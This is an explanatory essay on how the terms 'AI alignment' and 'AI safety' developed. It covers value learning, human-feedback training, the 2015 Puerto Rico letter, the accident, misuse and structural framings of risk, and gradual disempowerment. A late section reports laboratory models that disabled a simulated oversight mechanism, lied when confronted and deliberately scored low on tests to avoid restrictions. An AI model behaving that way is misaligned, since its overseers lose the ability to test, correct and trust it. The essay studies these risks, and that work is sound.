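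These researchers focused mainly on value learning, which had been one of six topics for MIRI. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without adopting drinking coffee as its own goal. The centre's researchers extended this to a game in which the person and the robot both earn points for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows them.

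"The Off-Switch Game" shows how the approach can help. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to bring its owner a benefit of 10 or a loss of 8.

- If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is half of 10 minus half of 8, which is 1.
- If it switches itself off, the benefit is 0.
- If it waits and lets the owner decide, she allows the plan when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the expected benefit is half of 10, which is 5.

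Waiting is therefore the robot's best choice. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan, the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as high as both E[U] and 0. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain what its owner wants, and waiting can become the worse choice if she often misjudges the plan.

The word "alignment" explains little of this. It was not in the centre's name, and Russell had discussed Friendly AI in his textbook five years before he wrote about value alignment. The word probably benefited more from his reputation than he did from using it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. *Superintelligence* had served that purpose before, but a philosopher wrote it.

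Other researchers applied the word "alignment" beyond superintelligence. Taylor (2016) wrote about ways to align machine-learning systems with their designers' intentions, and wanted methods that would still work on much more capable systems. In a talk at Google, Soares (2017) presented alignment research as a subfield of AI. Christiano offered funding for work on alignment, which he defined broadly in *AI alignment topics* as building AI that robustly advances human interests. In his call for proposals, he mainly sought work on topics outside the usual paradigms of AI research or from people with unusual backgrounds.

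*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* says the term became popular in 2018, when the researcher Rohin Shah launched an alignment newsletter in April and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in July. According to an editor's note on Wikipedia, its article on the "AI control problem" later became "AI alignment". OpenAI set up an alignment team and advertised jobs on it, and DeepMind published papers about alignment. The same account argues that nearly every current use of the term goes back at least partly to MIRI. If so, MIRI gave the largest laboratories the name for a specialism despite having very few academic allies, though many people at those laboratories meant something narrower by it.

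### A product that follows instructions

Most AI researchers ignored the problem until language models made it a practical one. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict the next piece of text, and it did not reliably use its abilities as people wanted. If someone typed a list of English fruits with their French names and stopped after "Apple", it would usually add "Pomme", but if they just asked for a translation, it might produce something else.

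The remedy came from people who worked on alignment. In 2017, Christiano had helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI with researchers at DeepMind. In the version used for language models, people rank several answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

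In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a researcher who had worked on these questions for years recalls that they went from being seen as nonsense to being a central part of AI "almost overnight". The timing is strong evidence that the name didn't cause this change. The word "alignment" had been available since 2014, but most researchers adopted it only once it described something that made a product work. The word's neutrality may have helped. A company could announce that it had aligned its chatbot, but saying "we have made it Friendly" would have sounded like a joke or a much bigger promise.

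In July 2023 OpenAI gave the older problem its own name when it announced a team for "superalignment", or aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Human feedback would not be enough for such systems, because people could not reliably judge their answers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems.

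Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. He was leaving with a grievance, but he knew better than almost anyone what the team had received. The team's name had attracted a public promise of resources that few research groups could match, but it gave the team no way to make the company keep that promise.

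### Did the laboratories misuse the word?

Some researchers felt that companies had taken "alignment", a word about survival, and applied it to customer service. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes a system that does what people want from one that wants to do what they want, and objects that a company can easily present the first as evidence of the second. When developers call a model aligned, they usually mean that it seems aligned to them. They have not shown that it would stay aligned when nobody is checking, or that the same training would work on a much more intelligent system. Even perfect alignment would leave open whose wishes the AI serves. A company could align it with profit, and a small group could use it to seize power.

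Christiano largely disagreed that the laboratories had corrupted the term. He pointed out that "alignment" had never meant only "AI does not kill everyone". Russell and MIRI had both defined it more broadly from the start, and he thought the critics had been careless with definitions themselves. His test for language models separates capability from alignment, which the critics conflate. Training a model to understand an instruction better improves its capability, while training it to follow an instruction it already understands is alignment, even if the purpose is commercial.

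Christiano is right about the history, and his test is sensible. But the test doesn't address the other half of the complaint, because a model that complies in ordinary use may still do so for the wrong reasons, and human feedback rewards answers that people like, whatever the model's goals are.

In 2026 laboratories still use "alignment" for the training that makes an assistant helpful and obedient, but they also use it for tests of whether a model deceives its users, sabotages their work or tries to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has reported such tests since 2025 under the heading "alignment assessment". The British government has named a research fund the Alignment Project. Bensinger has given up on a single definition and now asks only that people specify intent alignment or outcome alignment when the difference matters. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, a discussion among effective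 altruists, he accepted "AGI existential safety" as the name for the larger goal and kept "alignment" for the technical part.

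## AI safety and the Puerto Rico conference of 2015

Ten days after MIRI announced its alignment agenda, about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics met in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer group less than a year old, organised the conference with help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER (2015), its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, already a donor to MIRI, paid for the conference.

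Conn (2015) wrote in *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* that few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed an open letter by the end. This is the organisers' own account, and the people who accepted the invitation were probably already sympathetic. Still, the signatures show that something had changed since the days of Friendly AI.

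### A letter that almost anyone could sign

The institute published the letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories, including the president of the main professional association for AI, the research director of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had done much to make modern neural networks work, also signed. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hibbard, the early critic of Yudkowsky's neglect of politics, signed too. The number of signatories later passed 8,000, and the association's magazine reprinted the text as a *Letter to the Editor*.

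The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has one central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It presents the research it calls for as an expansion of the field of AI, which had mostly developed techniques without regard to their purpose. It devotes more space to benefits, such as an end to disease and poverty, than to "potential pitfalls", the closest it comes to mentioning danger. The words "safety", "risk", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear. A researcher could therefore sign the letter without accepting that AI might kill anyone or that anything was wrong with their own work.

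The organisers attached a longer document of research questions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, began with the economy: which jobs AI would replace first, and what governments could do for people who lost them. They went on to liability for self-driving cars, privacy, and weapons that work without human control. Next came computer science, which they divided into four problems:

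- Verification: did the engineers build the system right?
- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can they stop intruders from manipulating it?
- Control: if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?

Validity was the old problem of giving a machine the right goal. The example came from Russell's textbook and was more ordinary than Yudkowsky's tiny smiling faces. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

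Only the last part of the document dealt with machines that might surpass people at most mental work. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that a non-negligible chance of building such machines was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. They did not claim that anyone would build them soon. The document treated MIRI's question of how to trust a system that rewrites itself as a problem of verification, the same heading it used for routine checks on software.

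Some supporters also thought about appearances. One asked online whether they should all sign, or hold back to avoid looking overexcited now that serious people were finally paying attention. Another replied that their names would go unnoticed among thousands of others.

Other groups found their own concerns in the letter. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, highlighted the questions about weapons. The trade magazine CIO ran a line about AI "developing beyond human control" under the headline *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. The line was more alarming than anything in the text. That summer the institute published a second letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The first letter also inspired a group of economists and business leaders to write their own about the economy.

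This is close to what Béland and Cox mean by a coalition magnet, a vague idea that influential people use to bring different groups together. The most informative signature is probably LeCun's, because he has since become one of the best-known critics of the extinction argument. In 2023 he publicly declined to sign the same institute's letter calling for a pause. However, the 2015 letter called for more research rather than a stop to work, so its milder vocabulary may not be the main reason he signed only that one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had also come out a few months before the conference, and neural networks were improving quickly, so many signatories may have been ready to sign something stronger.

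### What the money paid for

On 15 January Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research grants. He said he had signed the letter because "AI safety is important". The letter did not use the phrase "AI safety", but the institute went on to call the programme AI safety research and the grant winners AI safety teams. According to CSER, most of the gift was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

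The institute invited proposals for the first $6 million, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning projects, which would share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

Open Philanthropy contributed because it thought promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk had capped his contribution and required the institute to spend it evenly over three years, which made it hard to pay for shorter projects. Open Philanthropy also saw this as the first call for proposals on the subject aimed at mainstream academics, and it did not want good applicants to become discouraged and leave. It worried most that the research might turn out to be useless.

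The table sorts ten of the projects by topic. The funders highlighted these as examples, so they show the range of the programme but not how it divided the money.

| Topic | Led by | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (three projects) | Stuart Russell; Owain Evans; Paul Christiano | Let AI systems learn what people want |
| Superintelligence | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Keep a superintelligent system aligned with human values |
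| Explanation | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Have AI systems explain their decisions to people |
| Unfamiliar situations | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detect when something abnormal is happening |
| Uncertainty | Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Let a system judge how confident it should be |
| Economics | Michael Webb, Stanford | Keep the economic effects of AI beneficial |
| Weapons | Heather Roff | Keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control" |
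| Policy | A new Oxford–Cambridge centre | Study policy on AI |

Only Fallenstein's project was explicitly about superintelligence. The three projects on preferences continued the work on value learning that Russell and MIRI had called for. The other six would have seemed out of place in a programme called Friendly AI, and the ones on jobs and weapons would be worth doing even if AI never reached human level.

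The breadth confused some applicants, who told Open Philanthropy they could not tell which research was eligible. Open Philanthropy also found deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, somewhat under-represented, and thought budget pressure may have been part of the reason. The organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, though Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask them why.

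People who had worked on the subject for years remained well placed. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that MIRI submitted two proposals and that five applicants had ties to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Dewey had helped draft the research priorities and was heavily involved in running the competition. He was also a friend and former colleague of a GiveWell analyst who took part in the funding decision. Muehlhauser, who had signed the letter as head of MIRI, was by then a GiveWell analyst.

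The mild wording probably influenced who applied more than it influenced the funders. Musk was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Open Philanthropy had made "risks from artificial intelligence" one of its priorities in March 2015, so neither needed a reassuring name. But a machine learning professor could tell colleagues about a grant for robust AI without having to defend the Singularity.

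### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, wrote an agenda for such professors with five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Christiano. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was about accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real system badly. In an accident, the designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it does something harmful that nobody expected.

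They identified five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Source of the accident | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer specified the wrong goal | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| The designer specified the wrong goal | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
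| People can judge the result but cannot do so often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The goal is right but the robot learns badly | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| The goal is right but the robot learns badly | Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

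A graduate student can start on these problems straight away, though they are harder than they look. A designer cannot list everything the robot should leave alone, so she might penalise all change. The penalty would be the distance d(s, s₀) between the room's current state s and its starting state s₀. But a robot with this penalty will also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

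Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, measured by how much information its choice of action carries about what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligence only to explain why they left it out. They thought people could discuss accidents without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They expected the same everyday problems to become more important as AI improved. Yudkowsky's institute had not connected everyday problems to more advanced AI in this way in its early years.

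Amodei and colleagues also defined the problem more narrowly than the grant programme had. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. Webb's study of the economy and Roff's study of weapons had both received AI safety funding a year earlier, and neither fits this definition. Later schemes listed accidents alongside misuse and structural risks.

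Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit *Concrete Problems* with setting the field's early technical agenda. *AI Safety for Everyone* reports that the number of peer-reviewed papers on AI safety has also grown faster since 2016, and assumes that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. Researchers who were putting neural networks into cars and hospitals would have had to study how the networks failed, whatever that work was called.

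### "Existential safety" as a correction

David Krueger, later a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and stretched it to cover problems such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing, in order to make their concern legitimate. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example and thinks the effort partly succeeded. But the term no longer showed who was worried about extinction. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

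Krueger says that he and others popularised the longer phrase to fight this dilution. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions for their potential to help prevent human extinction. They knew of no technical agenda that discussed extinction from AI at length. They suggested that this was partly because most of the relevant research also applies to smaller problems, which make for more concrete explanations, and partly because science fiction and sensational reporting had put some academics off.

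Critch and Krueger thought that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity, but that work on their faults could still matter. A method that keeps a self-driving car safe might also help with much more capable systems, but if it stopped working on those systems, it could give people a false sense of security. They thought fairness and accountability, both concerns of AI ethics, could also become matters of survival once AI had enough influence over the world. With their audience in mind, they focused on extinction rather than catastrophe in general partly because nearly everyone agrees that human survival is important.

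Krueger's account of the motive is plausible, but he is describing other people's intentions and he helped to promote the alternative. Amodei and colleagues said they avoided superintelligence for the sake of precision, though they may have wanted respectability as well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also believe the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They cite a passage in which MIRI explains why researchers should work on aligning future systems, but this is weak evidence of when people started to use the phrase. Both accounts could be true if people worried about extinction used the phrase first and later invited others to use it too.

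The term "existential safety" did not replace "AI safety". Krueger observes that many people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, even though the phrase also covers a wider set of concerns. He also objects to the older division into short-term and long-term safety because it was based on the assumption that existential risk was far off. That division resembles the headings that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used in 2015.

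*AI Safety for Everyone* supports the broad sense of "AI safety" with a survey of published research. The survey covers 383 papers, screened from a November 2023 search of two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work and from papers traced through 11 influential ones. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring. The least common of the eight types of risk was undesirable behaviour, which includes the question of whether an AI would let people correct it. The method favours this ranking, because the search terms included "robust", a standard word for statistical methods that cope with bad data, and because the survey mostly left out preprints and online forums, where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. The survey does show that many researchers were working on the safety of AI systems without any reference to extinction.

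Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the worry about dilution. They argue that under a broad definition, work on catastrophes loses its automatic priority but will still come first if it prevents the most harm. They also think the boundary between ethics and safety is artificial, because a language model learns to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions from the text it is trained on. They would like laboratories to merge their ethics and safety teams.

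Their reply depends on funders accurately comparing the merits of very different projects. But a funder may be unable to tell how much a proposal would reduce the risk of extinction, and may instead choose work whose results are easier to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophes would not be judged more valuable than other work, which is unlikely to reassure people who want a separate term for it.

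### Who writes papers with whom

If the broad name had brought researchers together, people who study extinction or deception by AI should often write papers with people who study bias and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise.

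The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers on safety and 2,959 on ethics. Only 609 papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then mapped the links between the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field, which they take as evidence of a deep split.

The 83.1 percent figure probably exaggerates the split. The separate figures of 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors produce exactly 83.1 percent if the count includes only collaborations between authors labelled as safety or ethics. The calculation therefore seems to leave out mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the people on the map. That 51 percent also overstates how many people really work in both fields, because a single keyword from the second list is enough to label an author as mixed.

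Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration has little to do with the division between the fields.

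Their evidence on distance is similarly mixed. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. But they connect only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be linked this closely to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The two groups collaborate less than chance predicts, but the gap is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

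The data start five years after the Puerto Rico conference, so they cannot show whether the letter brought the two groups closer. The keyword lists are weak evidence that the letter had little lasting effect. Roytburg and Miller count "meaningful human control" and "job automation" as ethics topics, although in 2015 the Future of Life Institute had funded Roff and Webb to study weapons and the economy as part of an AI safety programme.

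## Accidents, misuse and structural risks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt only with accidents, or unintended harm. By early 2019, people who wrote about AI policy usually considered only accidents and misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories cover only the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They wanted analysts to take a structural perspective as well, and ask how a technology changes the incentives of people who are neither malicious nor careless.

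Their first example is the European railways of 1914, which ran as planned and which nobody misused. Armies depended on the railways' interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, though others dispute it.

### One crisis under three descriptions

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a dispute, and one uses AI to track the other's missile submarines. The system reports that the submarines are preparing to attack. Its commanders put their missiles on alert, the other side sees this and does the same, and a war begins that neither government wanted.

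This could be an accident. Perhaps the system mistook a naval exercise for an attack because its training data contained nothing similar. Engineers would then want to test it on unusual situations, make it report how confident it is, and give a human operator enough time to check the result.

It could also be misuse, if a third country fed the system false sonar data to provoke a war. Security officials would want to authenticate the data, restrict access to the system and find out who was responsible.

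An AI system that tracks submarines could be both accurate and secure and still make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and a country whose submarines are easy to find may lose that ability. It would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make this argument about AI and nuclear weapons in general, and admit that nobody knows how plausible it is. The remedy would have to come from diplomats, who could negotiate limits on tracking or ways to slow a crisis down.

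How the risk is described matters here because the remedies conflict. A more accurate tracking system is less likely to cause a war by mistake, but it is a greater threat to the other side's submarines. Competition can also rule out the engineers' remedy, since it takes time for an operator to stop and check the result. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Work knew that such weapons could fail, but this knowledge alone would not have kept them out of use.

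### Who each description brought in

| Description | Who joined | Methods they brought | Where they found money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Machine learning researchers, safety engineers | Tests on unfamiliar data, tools to explain a system's decisions, mathematical safety limits | The Future of Life Institute's grants of 2015 |
| Misuse | Specialists in cybersecurity, counterterrorism and, later, biosecurity | Simulated attacks, rules for disclosing flaws, limits on access | AI companies' safeguards, the British institute's criminal misuse team |
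| Structure | Political scientists, economists, a few historians and sociologists | Theories of deterrence and competition, employment data, historical comparison | The Center for the Governance of AI, at Oxford |

The last column doesn't prove that the labels attracted the money. The 2015 grants came before the three-way division, and Dafoe was already director of the Oxford centre when he and Zwetsloot published their article.

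Engineers studied accidents long before anyone called the subject AI safety. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces one line of this work to early remote-controlled robots and research on how people operate machines. Its methods draw heavily on aerospace. For example, a self-driving car may plan to change lanes assuming that other drivers will make room. Engineers can calculate which positions the car could end up in and add a rule that takes over if the other drivers do something unexpected. Andrus and colleagues treat AI safety as a separate field that began with concern about extinction, and they found little exchange between the two.

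The word "accident" was also useful with officials, who have long experience of accidents in other industries. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, warned policymakers that fragile AI systems could cripple power plants, hospitals and weapons.

Toner had also worked on the best-known report about misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford that brought AI safety researchers together with experts on drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors included people from a cybersecurity company, a defence think tank and a digital rights group. Amodei was also an author, as were Owain Evans and Heather Roff, who had both won AI safety grants in 2015. The misuse framing therefore added security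 specialists to an existing group of AI safety researchers.

Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into those to digital, physical and political security. One of their digital examples is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a message to deceive a particular person. A convincing message takes research and time, so attackers have had to choose between sending a few good messages and many crude ones, but AI could write a good message for every target. The physical examples include swarms of small drones, and the political ones include mass surveillance and targeted propaganda.

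Brundage and colleagues proposed borrowing remedies from computer security. Researchers would hire people to attack their systems and find weaknesses, and would report flaws privately before publishing them. They also questioned the habit of publishing everything, and suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks first. This was a bigger demand than any in the 2015 open letter, because AI researchers would have to treat their own results as possible weapons.

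Biological weapons were not one of the three domains in 2018. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, has a section on them. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make such weapons. Biosecurity therefore probably became a central topic more because AI improved than because people used the word "misuse". The companies also investigate who uses their models for attacks, which resembles intelligence work, and they have reported use by groups associated with governments.

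Brundage and colleagues left out some dangers that they called real and urgent, including mass unemployment, races in which competitors neglect safety, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act so fast. None of these dangers requires a malicious person. Dafoe was one of the 26 authors, and a year later he and Zwetsloot wrote an article that classed dangers like these as structural risks.

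Zwetsloot and Dafoe said that social scientists and historians should join the engineers and security experts, because such scholars study how wars or segregation can come about without anyone wanting them. They complained that social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI, with some exceptions in economics.

Economists have since become much more visible. Bengio and colleagues rely on them for a section on jobs, which reports, for instance, that writers on one online labour platform earned 5.2 percent less four months after ChatGPT's release. It is hard to credit the structural perspective with this change, since economists have studied automation for decades and would have wanted to measure ChatGPT's effects anyway.

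### Accidents with a structural cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed looking at any risk structurally, including risks that at first look like accidents. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

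More engineers might have helped, but they would not have changed the incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought reducing the risk also required regulation and clear legal liability. A government can adopt such measures within its own country, but they are much harder to create between countries, where no authority can impose them.

Later writers often turned the perspective into a third category, which caused some confusion. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the category has vague boundaries if it is defined as risks in which structural causes are especially important. Nearly every accident at a company, for example, has something to do with deadlines and competitors.

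The categories also affect who gets blamed, though people disagree about how. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant placed negligence between accident and misuse, since a negligent company does not intend the harm but could have avoided it. Rohin Shah replied that calling a product failure an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. If he is right, a company that wants to avoid responsibility should prefer to call its failures structural, which is surely the opposite of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted.

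### An AI that deceives its developers

Suppose an AI deliberately does badly on a safety test so that its developers will not restrict it. No human attacker is involved, so this is not misuse, but it isn't an ordinary fault either. Engineers normally find a fault by testing, repair it and test again. That method fails if the system behaves well only while people watch it, a possibility Bostrom had warned about.

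Researchers have produced simple forms of this behaviour in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, after being told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

The scheme in *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three categories:

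- Malicious use: crime and fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues discuss deception under loss of control, so it counts as a malfunction, like invented facts and faulty code. They define it by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This definition avoids the question of whether an AI can intend anything, but it also leaves out intent, which made deception hard to classify.

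The remedies they discuss fit the category less well. They say the danger depends on the importance of the systems an AI works with, what it can access and what it has permission to do. A security officer would assess an employee who might be a spy in the same way. Deterrence and punishment are also security methods, but they would be of little use against an AI. This problem therefore needs methods from both engineering and security, as did the break-in at Hugging Face.

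Loss of control falls into more than one category. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could design or instruct an AI to escape control, which would be malicious. Their section on systemic risks partly covers a slower loss of control, in which people rely on AI until they no longer make the important decisions.

Another solution is to describe each risk on several scales instead of using a single list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses scales that include whether the harm is intentional, what kind of entity causes it and how many agents take part. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and the work of many agents. On such a scheme, harm from a deceptive AI could count as intentional even without a human attacker. This is more accurate, but several scales are harder to remember than three categories, and they don't show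 which government department should deal with the problem.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious structural argument so far, describing how humanity could lose power without an accident, an attacker or a rebellious machine. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without people. Wages have made up around 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for around 70 percent of spending.

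Kulveit and colleagues then ask what happens if AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses customers to one that doesn't. As wages disappear, most people lose their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies no longer needs its citizens' work and has less reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the companies and giving the money to everyone, would make people depend on the state when the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making redistribution less likely. In the mildest outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the worst, people cannot afford to live because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

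This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the usual alignment research would be enough. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI and improving democratic procedures, but admit that nobody has a convincing plan. They also call for help from economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar appeal six years earlier.

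Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues originally called the risks "systemic" and AI development "incremental" in the title of their paper. The version for a machine learning conference, *Position*, dropped both words and stated in its title that "Humanity Faces Existential Risk". The Future of Life Institute had left the extinction argument out of its 2015 open letter to AI researchers, but ten years later it could appear in a paper's title.

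*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main objection, that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or leave some people in power. If AI does all the work, company owners will receive the income. If AI systems somehow earn wages, governments can tax them. The few people running the leading states and laboratories would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them and an obvious interest in cooperating before they lost everything. The post guesses that everybody losing power even though alignment works is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that a slow problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins.

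The post suggests that some of the political problems would disappear if everyone had an AI to represent their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by one of the paper's co-authors, argues that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces expensive lawyers, but they are human and she may outwit them. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the best model the company could buy. The company's systems could also work together easily, while millions of personal ones would serve people who want different things. The co-author concludes that people would still need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

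This reply works for ordinary citizens, but it doesn't explain why the company's owners would lose power too. A reader asked almost the same question under the post: why would companies do things that are catastrophic for their shareholders? On the present arguments, extreme inequality seems much more likely than everyone losing power, though such inequality would be bad enough to justify much of the same research.

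The disagreement is also partly about the word "alignment". If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants, a world full of aligned AI could still go badly for most people. In Yudkowsky's broad sense, an AI that contributed to such an outcome would not be aligned, so the objection would be true by definition.

Writing from a social science perspective, Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to fight back, perhaps long before AI can replace them, because they will act on what they believe is coming. A bank can likewise fail because enough customers expect it to. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that competition would weaken it. But Jedlička is right that they say little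 about strikes, mass movements or sudden political change, the subjects social scientists know best.

### Staff and money

Misuse appears to receive more attention than structural risks, although the available figures do not fit the three categories neatly. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many of the other risks. Most of the 1,000 presumably work on what Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call accidents.

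*International AI Safety Report 2026* has 26 pages on malicious use, 13 on malfunctions and 12 on systemic risks, which is another rough indication of how much attention each receives. The section on systemic risks covers jobs and personal autonomy. There is no separate section on nuclear crises, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example in 2019. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope in 2026 and dropped privacy, another of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples.

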